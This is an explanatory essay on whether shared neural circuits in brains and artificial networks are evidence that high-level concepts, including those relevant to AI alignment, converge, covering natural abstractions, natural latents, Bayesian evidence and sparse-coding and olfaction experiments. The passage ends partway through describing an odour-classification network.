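# Whether convergence of low-level neural circuits is evidence that high-level concepts converge

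## The circuits, the concepts and the argument that joins them

Animal brains contain small, regular arrangements of neurons that do recognisable jobs, such as detecting edges in an image or tracking which way the animal is facing. An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units whose connections change during training until the network does some task well. Researchers sometimes find arrangements in trained networks that are much like the ones in brains, although nobody put them there. This is an example of convergence, in which separately formed systems, biological or artificial, develop similar internal structure.

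Some writers argue that because low-level circuits converge, high-level concepts will too. In its simplest form, their argument is that evolution and training have produced the same circuits from different materials and by different means, so the world must favour certain ways of representing it. On this view, any sufficiently capable mind will develop those representations. Since human concepts are representations too, such a mind will share them, including the concepts of an object, an agent and perhaps even what is good.

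A concept, in this argument, is a summary that groups many different situations under one idea, which makes it far more abstract than an edge detector. "Tree", for example, covers a birch in fog, a bonsai and a row of poplars seen from a train, which have very little in common as patterns of light.

Neuroscientists have a case for the argument's first step. Simony, Grossman and Malach (2024), in *Brain-machine convergent evolution*, argue that parallels between brains and artificial networks are informative because the two are so different. Biologists reason this way about wings. Birds and bats did not inherit wings from a common ancestor, so the demands of flight better explain why both have them. But Simony and colleagues use the parallels to work out what a given kind of neuron is for. They infer from a shared circuit that its function is shared, which is a much weaker claim than that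 the two systems share a concept.

Jan Kirchner goes further in *Jan's Shortform*. He notes that animals from fruit flies to macaques have neurons that respond to lines at one angle, and he points to resemblances between brains and artificial networks. He then suggests that "broad principles or abstractions" underlie cognition across species. That phrase conflates principles of brain design, which are regularities that neuroscientists notice in brains, with abstractions, which here are a brain's concepts of the world. His examples are decent evidence of common design principles, but inferring common abstractions from those principles takes a further argument.

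### Four circuits

A neuron's receptive field is the pattern of input, or the region of space, to which it responds. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who began recording from the visual cortex of cats in the late 1950s, found neurons that responded to an edge at a particular angle in one small patch of the view. A neuron tuned to upright edges, for example, fires when a flagpole against a bright sky falls on its patch. If the pole tilts far enough, that neuron goes quiet and others start firing. The University of Basel's *The Foundations of Cognition* presents these cells as the first stage of a hierarchy in which later cells combine edges into motion and shape, and still later cells combine those into meaningful patterns. It acknowledges that this is far from the richness of real objects but finds it "easy to imagine" how the rest happens, and that ease is a good part of the argument's appeal.

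The early circuits for smell group signals by receptor type rather than detecting edges. Each sensory neuron in a mouse's nose carries one of roughly a thousand types of receptor, and neurons of the same type are scattered among all the others. Their fibres nevertheless run to the same one or two spots on each side of the brain, where they meet in a tiny ball of tissue called a glomerulus. The smell of a ripe banana therefore activates one set of glomeruli and the smell of petrol another.

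A ring attractor stores a direction. It is a type of attractor network, which means its connections hold its activity in one of a set of stable patterns. In a ring attractor, these patterns form a circle. Each neuron represents one heading. Neurons for similar headings excite each other and neurons for distant headings suppress each other, so activity gathers into a single bump. When the animal turns left, signals about the turn move the bump around the circle by a matching amount. When the lights go out, the bump stays where it is, so the animal still has a record of which way it faces. In the fruit fly, the neurons also form a physical ring, near the middle of the brain.

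As a rat wanders over a floor, each of its grid cells fires at many separate places and stays mostly silent in between. These places form a repeating hexagonal lattice, like the corners of equilateral triangles tiling the floor. Many neuroscientists connect grid cells with path integration, which means keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements. Grid cells are also the best-known case of likeness between brains and machines. Quanta Magazine (2018) reported on a network that learned path integration for a simulated agent and developed units with the same hexagonal pattern.

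Some likenesses between brains and machines do not count as convergence, because somebody copied one from the other. *Evolution of Brains and Computers* (Solé and Seoane, 2022) discusses how engineers have looked to nervous systems for ideas since the early decades of computing. The convolutional network, the standard design for image recognition, descends from a model that Kunihiko Fukushima based on Hubel and Wiesel's cells, so its small receptive fields are inherited. But if the network also comes to prefer edges at particular angles, that preference is a candidate for convergence, because nobody built it in.

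### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The argument's conclusion, that capable minds will share human concepts, doesn't depend on neuroscience. It is close to what the alignment researcher John Wentworth calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. The hypothesis is that, for most systems, the information that matters to things far away fits into a summary much smaller than a full description of the system, and that these summaries are the objects and categories people ordinarily think with. It also holds that many kinds of mind, built in different ways, will learn roughly the same summaries.

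John Wentworth's standard example is a box of gas. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), he points out that every collision between molecules multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their speeds. Soon the only information still useful for prediction is the quantities that collisions cannot change: the total energy, the number of particles and the volume of the box. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to base their predictions on those three numbers. Here the claim about minds nearly follows from the claim about the world. But the gas is an easy case because conservation laws determine the summary, and it is much less obvious what would determine it for "tree" or "promise".

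*Natural Abstractions*, a long 2023 review by Erik, Leon and Lawrence, breaks the hypothesis into smaller claims. An easily missed one is that useful summaries are roughly discrete, with clear gaps between them. For example, a mind could track a spinning gear's rotational speed *v* and temperature *T*, or it could track the mixture *av* + *bT* for any numbers *a* and *b*. If every mixture were equally useful, the possible concepts would form a continuum, and two minds would hardly ever settle on the same one.

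The natural abstraction hypothesis does not require every mind to have every concept. Someone who has never seen snow lacks the concept, but picks it up from very few examples. Erik and colleagues extend this to machines. On their reading of Wentworth, a general-purpose system can in principle learn any natural abstraction once it encounters the thing in question, unless the abstraction is too complex for the system to represent.

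*The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, an earlier exposition, makes a further claim, called "human-compatibility", that the small summaries are the ones people use in everyday thought and language. This claim could be false even if the others are true. Many kinds of minds might agree on a set of summaries, but people might use only some of them, or the summaries might not line up with human words. Circuits provide little direct evidence about this claim, because people don't think or talk in terms of structures like glomeruli.

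The hypothesis matters most to people working on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. What people want mostly concerns high-level things. Erik and colleagues observe that people care about their families or music, not about quantum wavefunctions. To give an AI such a goal, somebody has to direct it at the right concept. In *Hebbian Natural Abstractions*, a series that tries to derive the hypothesis from how brains learn, Sam and Jan illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary conversation. A person tells a powerful AI that people value trees and points to a few in a back garden. The AI assumes that only those trees count and prepares to measure their molecules. The person then points to the neighbour's garden as well, but one of the trees there is made of papier-mâché. Two people seldom misunderstand each other this way because their mental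 maps are already alike, and Sam and Jan suggest that an AI that formed its concepts as people do might avoid the problem too.

The answer matters more for some concepts than for others. If AI systems share human concepts of objects, researchers who look inside them have some hope of recognising what they find. Wentworth's plan for alignment relies on this, because it involves looking through the AI's internal concepts for a good target and then redirecting the system's search for solutions towards it. The concept of an agent matters because alignment researchers state their whole problem in terms of agents and what they are trying to do, yet have no robust definition of agency. Erik and colleagues think it plausible that agency is itself a natural abstraction, in which case there is a right definition to find.

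Convergence on human values would help alignment the most, but it is also the least certain kind. If human values are a natural abstraction, Erik and colleagues write, even very simple alignment schemes might work. But a machine could understand the things people care about very well, including trees and happy people, without having any concept that matches what people mean by "good". If the natural abstraction hypothesis is entirely wrong, researchers may have to put far more effort into making AI systems use human concepts.

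### Format and content

Suppose two people map the same town. One draws it, and the other lists coordinates for every building, street corner and bend in the river. The drawing and the list have the same content, meaning that they record the same distinctions in the world, such as where the school is and which streets meet. A patient person could produce either from the other. They differ in format, which is how the information is laid out. The drawing shows at a glance that the river separates the school from the station, while the list is better for working out the distance between them to the metre.

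If instead both people draw their maps at the same scale and with the same symbols, but one marks the pubs and the other the sewers, the maps have the same format but different content.

The content of a brain or network is the set of distinctions in the world that it represents, and the format is how that information is arranged across its neurons. The ring attractor's content is a heading, and its format is a bump of activity on a ring, where an engineer would probably have used a single number in degrees. A grid cell carries information about position in the format of a lattice. The tidy sorting that people notice in glomeruli is also format. Edge detectors involve both, since distinguishing angles is a matter of content and assigning different angles to different cells is a matter of format.

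The natural abstraction hypothesis is mainly about content. Wentworth writes that his theory of natural latents has a lot to offer on what information has to pass between parts of a system, but much less on how to represent it. Natural latents are variables that make the parts of a system independent of one another and that an observer can recover from any one part. Many of the celebrated similarities between brains and machines are in format. Systems that share a format may also share content, as when two systems both store heading on a ring, but the maps of pubs and sewers show that they need not.

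Format still matters in practice for alignment. A network might contain everything there is to know about what people value, but spread over millions of units in a form that no researcher could find or use. The hopeful case that Erik and colleagues consider requires human values to have a simple representation inside the AI, and that simplicity is a matter of format.

### What it is that converges

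Writers use the word "convergence", or the borrowed phrase "convergent evolution", for several kinds of agreement, and one kind can occur without another. Simony and colleagues apply it to what individual areas and neurons respond to. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2026) applies it to similarity between whole internal representations, measured by comparing AI models with brain scans. Erik and colleagues, in one sentence about image-recognition networks, mention similar circuits, correlated neurons, similar representations and a similar order in which networks learn to classify examples.

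A neuron's tuning is the set of inputs that make it fire. Two systems agree in tuning if, for each neuron in one, there is a neuron in the other that responds to the same inputs.

A neuron's wiring is the set of connections that produces its tuning, and different wiring can produce the same tuning. A neuron that fires when an animal faces north might belong to a ring attractor, or it might take its signal from a magnetic sense. The two would normally look alike, but if the magnetic signal disappeared, only the neuron in the ring would keep firing. The arrangement of neurons in the tissue can also vary. In some animals, edge-detecting cells form "pinwheels", which Stanford University describes as maps in which each segment stands for a different angle. Kirchner notes that other animals have no pinwheels, though cells tuned to angles are widespread.

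The pattern of similarities between representations is more abstract. To compare these patterns, researchers show a brain and a network the same pictures, such as a cat, a dog and a lorry. For each pair of pictures, they calculate how far apart the two responses are within the brain, then do the same within the network. With *n* pictures there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to compare. If the cat and dog are close together in both systems and the lorry is far from them, the patterns match. They can match even if one system has a thousand times as many neurons as the other. Comparing these patterns is a common way to assess representational alignment, the general term for measured similarity between the internal representations of two systems.

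Two systems can have exactly the same pattern of similarities even when no neuron in one resembles any neuron in the other. For example, one list might give the position of each place in a town as kilometres east and north of the town hall, and another as kilometres north-east and north-west. A church at (3, 4) on the first list is at about (4.95, 0.71) on the second. It is 5 kilometres from the hall on both lists, since 3² + 4² and 4.95² + 0.71² both equal 25, apart from rounding. The distance between every other pair of places is also the same on both lists. If each coordinate is the activity of a neuron, the two systems have the same pattern of similarities although every neuron is tuned differently.

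Behaviour is what the system does, as seen from outside. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes two people, Alice and Bob, who give roughly the same odds on any bet they can think of. Alice predicts a series of numbers by assuming they are rolls of one biased die, while Bob uses a large, complicated neural network. Alice's model has a variable for the die's bias, but the matching odds alone do not establish whether anything in Bob's network corresponds to it.

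## When agreement at one level is evidence about another

The argument from circuits to concepts infers one kind of agreement from another, so it needs a reason to think the first makes the second more likely. In probability theory, an observation supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A wet pavement is good evidence of rain in most towns, but poor evidence in a town where a lorry washes the streets every morning, because there the pavement would be wet anyway.

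### How much one circuit is worth

Let *C* be the hypothesis that brains and capable machines share high-level concepts, and let *E* be the observation that they have developed some of the same circuits. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

*P*(*C* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *C*) *P*(*C*) / [*P*(*E* | *C*) *P*(*C*) + *P*(*E* | not *C*) *P*(not *C*)]

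where the upright bar means "given". Take someone who starts out undecided, with *P*(*C*) = 0.5, and who thinks that circuits would converge with probability 0.9 if concepts did. To get any further, this person has to decide how likely circuits are to converge if concepts do not. If the answer is 0.8, the new probability is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 0.53. If the answer is 0.3, it is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75. These numbers are only illustrative, but the circuits are equally striking in both cases, and in one of them they barely matter.

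In the first case, if researchers had looked for shared circuits and found none, the same person's probability that concepts converge would have dropped from 0.5 to 0.33, a change of 0.17. Finding the circuits raises it by only 0.03. Shared circuits were likely whether or not concepts converge, so finding them is weak evidence for concept convergence, while not finding them would have been stronger evidence against it.

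So the dispute is mostly about *P*(*E* | not *C*), which is high whenever something other than shared concepts would produce the circuit. Edge detectors look like such a case. As Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) note in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, the classic explanation for why people, mice and computer models all have them is that they are the best way to break down natural images with limited energy. That explanation doesn't depend on concepts, so an animal with no concept of a tree would need edge detectors just as much.

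*Brain-machine convergent evolution*, by Simony and colleagues, infers a shared function from a shared circuit. That inference does better on this test, because systems as different as a brain and a machine would seldom share a useless pattern. Rafael Malach, one of the paper's authors, had earlier compared how a brain and a deep network respond to faces. In Weizmann USA's *Improving Health & Medicine*, he likens the resemblance to that between aeroplanes and the wings of insects, birds and mammals, and concludes that the shared patterns are crucial to recognising faces. Aeroplanes are a slightly weak example, since their inventors had seen birds. Simony and colleagues also show that grid cells can work like the fixed wave patterns from which a JPEG file rebuilds a photograph, with some loss of detail.

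An observation can be strong evidence for one hypothesis and almost none for another. Finding grid cells in both a rat and a simulated agent may be strong evidence about navigation but barely change the probability that the two share a concept of "agent".

### Why several findings can add up to little

Findings are independent here if, once we know whether concepts converge, learning about one circuit does not change the probability of the next finding. The effects of independent findings on the odds multiply. A finding with probability 0.9 if *C* is true and 0.3 if it is false triples the odds on *C*, so four independent findings of this kind would raise even odds to 81 to 1, a probability of nearly 0.99.

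Circuits that share a cause fail this condition. Suppose the first circuit has a probability of 0.9 if concepts converge and 0.3 if they do not, so that finding it raises the probability of convergence from 0.5 to 0.75. The next three circuits come from networks trained on similar images. Once the first circuit has appeared, each of the others has a probability of 0.95 if concepts converge and 0.90 if they do not. Finding all three raises the probability of convergence only from 0.75 to 0.78.

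Bosch and colleagues give reasons to think this is close to the real situation. People took the photographs that vision models learn from, people named the categories, and engineers borrowed parts of the design from the visual system. *Alignment between Brains and AI* has this problem despite its size. It compares 630 language and vision models with brain scans, in more than 60 million measurements. Better-performing models match the brain better, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. But the scans all come from one collection, the Natural Scenes Dataset. Bosch and colleagues point out that its pictures fall into relatively few kinds and that the volunteers kept their eyes fixed on the centre. The measurements are good evidence about how these models compare with those brains looking at those pictures, but they fall far short of 630 separate tests of whether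 an unfamiliar sort of mind would share human concepts.

Selective publication can weaken the evidence in a similar way. Suppose any one comparison between a brain and a network finds a match with probability 0.3 if concepts converge and 0.1 if they do not. If researchers chose the comparison in advance, a match triples the odds that concepts converge. But suppose a laboratory makes twenty independent comparisons and publishes a match if it finds one. It will find at least one with probability 1 − 0.7²⁰, or about 0.999, if concepts converge, and 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88, if they do not. Someone who starts with a probability of 0.5 that concepts converge, and hears only that the laboratory found a match, should raise it to just 0.53. Correcting for this requires a count of the failed comparisons, which a paper about one striking lattice may not include.

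### Three routes from circuits to concepts

Circuits are better evidence than this only if something connects them to concepts. Three connections are plausible, and they lead to different predictions.

Convergence of circuits may be evidence that concepts converge because the same pressures act at every level. All minds have limited energy and live in the same physical world, and whatever made their circuits converge may also make their concepts converge, even if the circuits don't contribute to the concepts. If this explanation is right, two systems with similar tasks and surroundings should share concepts even if their early circuits differ. Where their tasks differ, their concepts should differ too, even if their edge detectors are identical.

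Another possibility is that concepts are built from lower-level circuits, as in the hierarchy from edges to shapes to objects. If so, changing the early circuits should change the concepts, and a system that never had those circuits, such as a model that learns only from text, should lack some concepts or have distorted versions of them. Even then, shared circuits would not guarantee shared concepts, because the same circuits can be combined in different ways.

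The remaining possibility is reuse, in which circuits that evolved for one job also organise concepts. Grid cells might map animals by size and fierceness in the same way that they map locations on a floor. If so, their hexagonal firing pattern should also appear when people think about abstract things, and neuroscientists have looked for it. But the same kind of map could organise wines as easily as animals. Two systems could both use a lattice for their concepts and have no concept in common, so reuse would mainly lead to a shared format.

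The idea of shared pressures has a mathematical version. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) starts from the principle that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions to a hard task are more likely to be alike. It distinguishes two degrees of similarity between layers, the successive stages of a network. Two layers are weakly aligned if fixed weighted sums, plus constants, turn the activity of one into the activity of the other. They are strongly aligned if their units also match one to one, apart from scale. The two lists of town coordinates, which differed by a rotation, are only weakly aligned because their individual coordinates don't match in this way.

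After taking weighted sums, a network passes each unit's value through a simple non-linear step, such as replacing every negative number with zero. This step puts a kink in the unit's response that no weighted sum can smooth out. If two networks are weakly aligned both before and after the step, their kinks must therefore fall in the same places, so individual units must match. Yamins and Nayebi prove that the share of matching units is at least *m*/*d*, where *d* is the number of units in the layer and *m* is the smallest number the task requires. If a layer has 100 units and the task requires at least 80, then at least 80% of the units have a match in the other network.

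Yamins and Nayebi then show that if two networks are weakly aligned at their final layer and contain no redundant units, the layer before must be strongly aligned, and so must each earlier layer, apart from rare exceptions. On this account, edge detectors appear in early layers because the network's task is demanding. They conclude that convergence between networks and brains is probably inevitable where both are minimal solutions to hard tasks. They leave open whether real brains are minimal and whether learning steers networks towards the rare exceptions. Minimality is a strong assumption for a brain, in which many neurons do nearly the same job.

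If the final layer represents concepts, the theorem derives shared circuits from shared concepts, but the argument from circuits to concepts needs the reverse. The theorem raises *P*(*E* | *C*) from 0.9 to close to 1, but the probability of shared circuits if concepts do not converge is still 0.8. Using 1 instead of 0.9, the undecided person ends at 0.56 instead of 0.53. Bosch and colleagues observe that networks that recognise dog breeds pick out different image features from networks that recognise tumours. The theorem is compatible with both kinds of network beginning with edge detectors.

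The broader principle about hard tasks is more useful to people who expect concepts to converge, because it could apply to concepts directly. But it still applies only if the two systems are solving the same task. In image classification, systems share a task partly because people wrote the labels.

### What natural latents guarantee

John Wentworth's argument for shared concepts starts from the world and doesn't depend on circuits. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may explain them with different latents. A latent is a variable that a model uses but that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a die. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

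Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two things that both agents can observe, and let Λ be a latent. It is a natural latent over *X*₁ and *X*₂ if it satisfies two conditions:

- Mediation: *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ), so that the parts are independent once Λ is known.
- Redundancy: Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂, so that either part is enough to recover Λ.

Suppose someone takes two leaves from a tree that is equally likely to be a birch or an oak. The shape of a leaf reveals the species. Each leaf also has a 1 in 2 chance of having insect holes, whether or not the other leaf has them. The chance that a given leaf is a birch leaf with holes is 1/4, so if the leaves were independent, the chance of two such leaves would be 1/16. It is instead 1/2 × 1/4, or 1/8, because both leaves come from the same tree. Given that the tree is a birch, each leaf has holes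 with probability 1/2 and both do with probability 1/4, the product of their separate probabilities. The species therefore mediates between the leaves. It is also redundant, since either leaf alone reveals it, so it is a natural latent.

Bob might track something more elaborate, such as both the species and whether the first leaf has holes. That also makes the leaves independent, and Alice can get her latent from his by ignoring the holes. But Bob cannot leave out the species, because then he could not explain why the two leaves always match.

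Wentworth and Lorell prove this in general. They assume that Alice and Bob divide what they see into the same two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂, give the same probability to every combination of the two, and each use a latent that accounts for all the dependence between them. Alice's latent is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" holds because any information the two parts share must pass through Bob's latent. The "only if" holds because Bob could use all of *X*₁ or all of *X*₂ as his latent, so Alice's must be recoverable from each of them alone.

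The theorem tolerates error, which matters because few things satisfy its conditions exactly. In one example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does it again with the same coin. Every possible bias is equally likely beforehand. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, and on average the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair toss. Since the flips are independent given the coin's bias, the theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side.

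This argument relies heavily on an agreed division into parts, because the division can determine whether information is redundant. Erik and colleagues describe two particles that are always on the same side of a line's midpoint. If an observer records the two positions, either one reveals the side, so that information is redundant. The redundancy disappears if the observer instead records the particles' centre of mass and the distance between them, although this description is just as complete. Wentworth answers that physical influences act locally, so physics itself gives a reason to divide the world into neighbouring patches. His critics doubt that this is enough, because physicists routinely use centres of mass.

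The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists, not that any mind will use the natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell still expect many minds to use natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the parts and so should suit any system that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel. They present this as an intuitive argument.

### Information without an encoding

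A translation between two minds' concepts can exist but be useless because no one can compute it. Erik and colleagues object that all the results about natural abstractions concern information and leave out how a system encodes it. Their example is a one-way permutation, a scrambling procedure that is easy to run forwards and practically impossible to run backwards. Every scrambled message has exactly one original, so it contains all the information in the original. If Bob's mind stored its concepts in scrambled form, Alice's latent would still be a function of his, but no one could compute it. People who hope that an AI will share human concepts mean that the concepts will be recognisable, which can't be expressed in information theory.

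Wentworth fully agreed with this criticism and said that encoding was already his main focus. The 2025 theorem is still about which variables determine which others, so the objection applies to it too. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, made a related point in a comment on the review by Erik and colleagues. Two agents can come to believe in the same world while their beliefs have different internal structures, and she thought this kind of agreement was too weak for natural abstractions.

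The theory of natural latents concerns what information a system represents, whereas most of the circuit findings that people cite for it concern how the system encodes that information. The theorem would apply equally whether an animal stored its heading on a ring or in degrees, so the presence or absence of a shared ring is only weak evidence about the theory.

Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studies when similar behaviour implies similar internal structure. He models an agent's picture of the world as a machine with hidden states that takes in actions and gives out observations. If any such machine is allowed, two of them can produce the same behaviour without containing even approximately the same simpler machine. But in some restricted families, under further conditions, the smallest machines that behave almost alike also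 have almost the same structure. In one such family, the last state, action and observation together determine the next state. In another, the states are points in a space and the machine moves between them by linear operations. Matching behaviour can therefore be evidence of matching structure, provided there is some independent reason to think that both minds belong to the same restricted family.

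### Explanations of why systems agree

Cifuentes presents these results as partial support for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that neural networks with different aims, data and kinds of input are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. In the analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and a good enough model learns to represent the things that cast them.

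The hypothesis rests on three ideas about training. Networks tend to settle on simple solutions. Larger networks can express more solutions, so two of them are more likely to have a good one in common. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a single task, which is close to the principle that Yamins and Nayebi formalise. Someone who accepts these ideas will think circuits and concepts converge for the same reason, and will therefore put *P*(*E* | not *C*) fairly low.

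Bosch and colleagues accept that networks and brains are often alike but explain it differently. An animal's *Umwelt* is the slice of the world that it can sense, understand and act on. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers but cannot see red. Under the Umwelt Representation Hypothesis, a system's representations depend on its senses, body, goals and resources, and two systems' representations agree where these overlap. The usual result is partial alignment, in which some systems share some representations. On this view *P*(*E* | not *C*) can be high, since animals may face the same problem with light but use it for quite different purposes.

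Critics of the claim that all capable systems converge on one best representation rely mainly on the pattern of differences between systems. If systems were converging in this way, the remaining differences should look like random error, but they often look like adaptations. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor where people have three, and Bogong moths have visual neurons that serve as a star compass. Image-recognition networks tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape. These differences are a serious problem for the claim, but much less of a problem for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which allows different minds to learn different parts of a shared set of abstractions.

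A defender of the Platonic view could reply that bees and today's networks are too small, or have seen too little, to converge. Bosch and colleagues doubt that a bee with a bigger brain and more data would arrive at human representations, but this prediction is untested. They also allow that some features may be universal. Sight, touch, whiskers and echolocation can all reveal that something solid is in the way, which makes "solid object" a better candidate for a universal concept than most.

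The convergent abstraction hypothesis, which dates from May 2026, is a middle position. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have much the same shape because it suits fast swimming, but they also all inherited a backbone, which evolved only once. Squid hunt in the same sea without a backbone and look nothing like a shark. The hypothesis is that learners in similar surroundings and under similar pressures likewise arrive at similar concepts, provided they also share whatever plays the part of the backbone.

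The need to compress is one of the strongest pressures toward shared concepts. Describing an apple atom by atom takes about 10²⁵ numbers, while describing it as a single object takes a handful, so almost any mind that models the physical world should find the concept of an object useful. Aliens would probably have arithmetic too, but would be less likely to have "chair" or "promise" unless they had studied people.

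The likeness between a classifier's concepts and people's can depend on a condition that ordinary photographs don't reveal. Image classifiers mostly agree with people on such photographs, but an attacker can make one label an apple a toaster by altering the picture so slightly that people barely notice. When researchers train classifiers to give the same answer at several resolutions at once, the alterations that still fool them start to make sense to people. For example, to turn a cloud into a mountain, the attacker has to draw a dark outline and leave the white parts as snow. A human-like concept of a mountain seems to have depended on a constraint that ordinary classifiers lack. The worry is greater for the concept of "good", where an AI might agree with people in every ordinary case and disagree in an extreme one.

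If high-level concepts are built on a shared circuit, finding that circuit in two systems removes one reason for their concepts to differ. If the circuit is only a solution to a particular problem, finding it in both shows only that they have faced a similar problem. Existing comparisons seldom separate these possibilities, because they mostly involve systems that learned from human photographs and text. Bosch and colleagues want researchers to train models on much more varied material, including neglected senses such as smell and echolocation. If a model trained only on echoes, to do the tasks a bat does, still grouped the world as people do, neither human data nor human goals could explain the agreement.

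## Edge detectors and odour glomeruli

Researchers have obtained both edge detectors and glomeruli from artificial systems that started with random connections. Because they chose the training problems, they can identify which parts of each problem produced the circuit and whether any of those parts resembled a concept.

### A sparse code for natural images

By the mid-1990s several groups had trained learning programs on photographs of natural scenes, hoping to get units like the edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex, and none had produced a full set. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), succeeded with an objective that has only two terms. They describe a small patch of an image as a sum of patterns:

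*I*(*x*, *y*) = Σᵢ *aᵢ* *φᵢ*(*x*, *y*)

Here *I*(*x*, *y*) is the brightness at each point, *φᵢ* is the *i*-th pattern, and *aᵢ* is the amount of that pattern in this particular patch. The patterns stay the same from one patch to the next and only the amounts change. If each pattern belongs to a model neuron, *aᵢ* is that neuron's activity. Learning consists of finding patterns that make the following cost small:

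*E* = Σ [*I*(*x*, *y*) − Σᵢ *aᵢ* *φᵢ*(*x*, *y*)]² + *λ* Σᵢ *S*(*aᵢ*/*σ*)

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the real patch and the rebuilt one at every point. It is zero when the patterns reproduce the patch perfectly. If this were the only term, any set of patterns rich enough to rebuild every patch would do, including one pattern per pixel.

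The second term is a penalty on activity, in which *σ* only sets the scale. The function *S* makes the penalty smaller when activity is concentrated in a few neurons than when it is spread over many. One version that Olshausen and Field used is *S*(*x*) = log(1 + *x*²). Suppose two neurons could describe a patch with activities of either 5 and 0 or 3 and 4. The sum of squares is 25 in both cases, but with *σ* = 1 the penalty is log 26, or about 3.26, in the first case and log 10 + log 17, or about 5.14, in the second. A code with few active neurons at any moment is called sparse. The constant *λ* sets how much accuracy is given up for sparseness.

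For each patch, the program found the amounts of the current patterns that made *E* smallest. It then adjusted the patterns to reduce *E* on average over many patches. The patches were 16 pixels square and came from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American north-west. After about 400,000 patches the patterns had settled, and the great majority of the 192 were short light and dark bands side by side. Each covered only part of the patch (localised), had its own angle (oriented) and matched detail of a particular coarseness (bandpass), as the receptive fields of the cortical cells do.

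A thin bright twig covering ten pixels of a patch shows why natural images give this result. Describing the twig with one-pixel patterns takes ten active neurons. Describing it with gratings, which are evenly spaced stripes filling the whole patch, takes many, because the stripes have to cancel out everywhere except along the twig. With a twig-shaped pattern, it takes only one. Natural scenes are full of short stretches of contour at every position and angle, so patterns of this shape keep the penalty low across many pictures. A pattern shaped like one particular tree would rarely be useful in another picture.

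The patterns the program learns depend on the images it is trained on. When Olshausen and Field trained it on artificial images made of scattered bright pixels, it learned single pixels, and when they used images made of a few gratings, it learned gratings. On this account, an animal whose surroundings looked like scattered dots should have dot detectors.

The sparseness term matters as much as the images. Principal components analysis, an older method, finds patterns that capture as much of the variation in the images as possible and whose amounts are uncorrelated with one another. On natural scenes it produces patterns that spread across the whole patch, and most of them do not resemble the receptive field of any known cortical cell. Shifting each grating in the images sideways at random, without changing its strength, destroys the edges but leaves these patterns looking the same. Edges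 form where many gratings line up, and correlations between pairs of pixels do not capture that alignment.

The match with the cortex is good but not perfect. The learned patterns are on average 1.3 times as long as they are wide, against about 2 for cells in the cortex, and they cover 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency, against about 1.5. The sparse code also doesn't explain some properties of early visual cells, such as their preference for one direction of movement. Olshausen and Field say that the more complicated responses at later stages of vision remain a challenge.

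### Edges without objects

The program had no labels, rewards or task. It had no information about which contours belonged together, and each patch was a thirty-second of the width of a photograph, so few patches can have contained a whole tree or animal. Edge detectors therefore need images with the statistics of natural scenes and some reason to keep activity sparse, but no notion of an object. Olshausen and Field's reason was that sparse activities are more independent of one another and so easier for later stages to use. For a brain, sparse activity also saves energy.

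So shared edge detectors are weak evidence that concepts converge, and their absence can be uninformative too. A model trained only on text has no images to encode, so its lack of edge detectors isn't evidence that it lacks a concept of "tree".

An edge detector still abstracts something. When a branch crosses a patch of sky, you can infer the angle of one half of its visible contour from the other, because the same physical boundary produced both. The angle summarises many pixels and usually reflects something in the world. But the same detector responds to the branch, its shadow on a wall and a stripe on a shirt. Nothing in the sparse-coding objective would also group those contours by what caused them.

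### Training a network to classify odours

Smell is a cleaner case of convergence than vision. Flies and mice have evolved separately for about 500 million years. Their odour receptors come from different gene families and their smell pathways develop differently, yet both have glomeruli. In *Evolving the olfactory system with machine learning*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2021) asked whether an artificial network would arrive at the same arrangement. They could compare the network's connections, as well as its neurons' responses, with the fly's because other researchers had already mapped much of the fly's wiring.

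A fly has about 50 types of receptor. Projection neurons carry the signal from each glomerulus further into the brain, and some of their branches reach the Kenyon cells, which the fly uses to learn what an odour means. The artificial network had a layer for each stage: 50 receptor types, 500 sensory neurons, 50 projection neurons and 2,500 Kenyon cells, followed by 100 output units, one for each class of odour.

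Each odour in this experiment was a list of 50 random numbers between 0 and 1, one for the activity of each receptor type. Wang and colleagues generated 200 odours as prototypes and randomly assigned two to each of 100 classes. Any other odour belonged to the class of its nearest prototype. A class could therefore combine two unrelated kinds of smell, as "breakfast" might combine coffee and bacon. With only one prototype per class, the task was too easy because a network could solve it without the intermediate layers.

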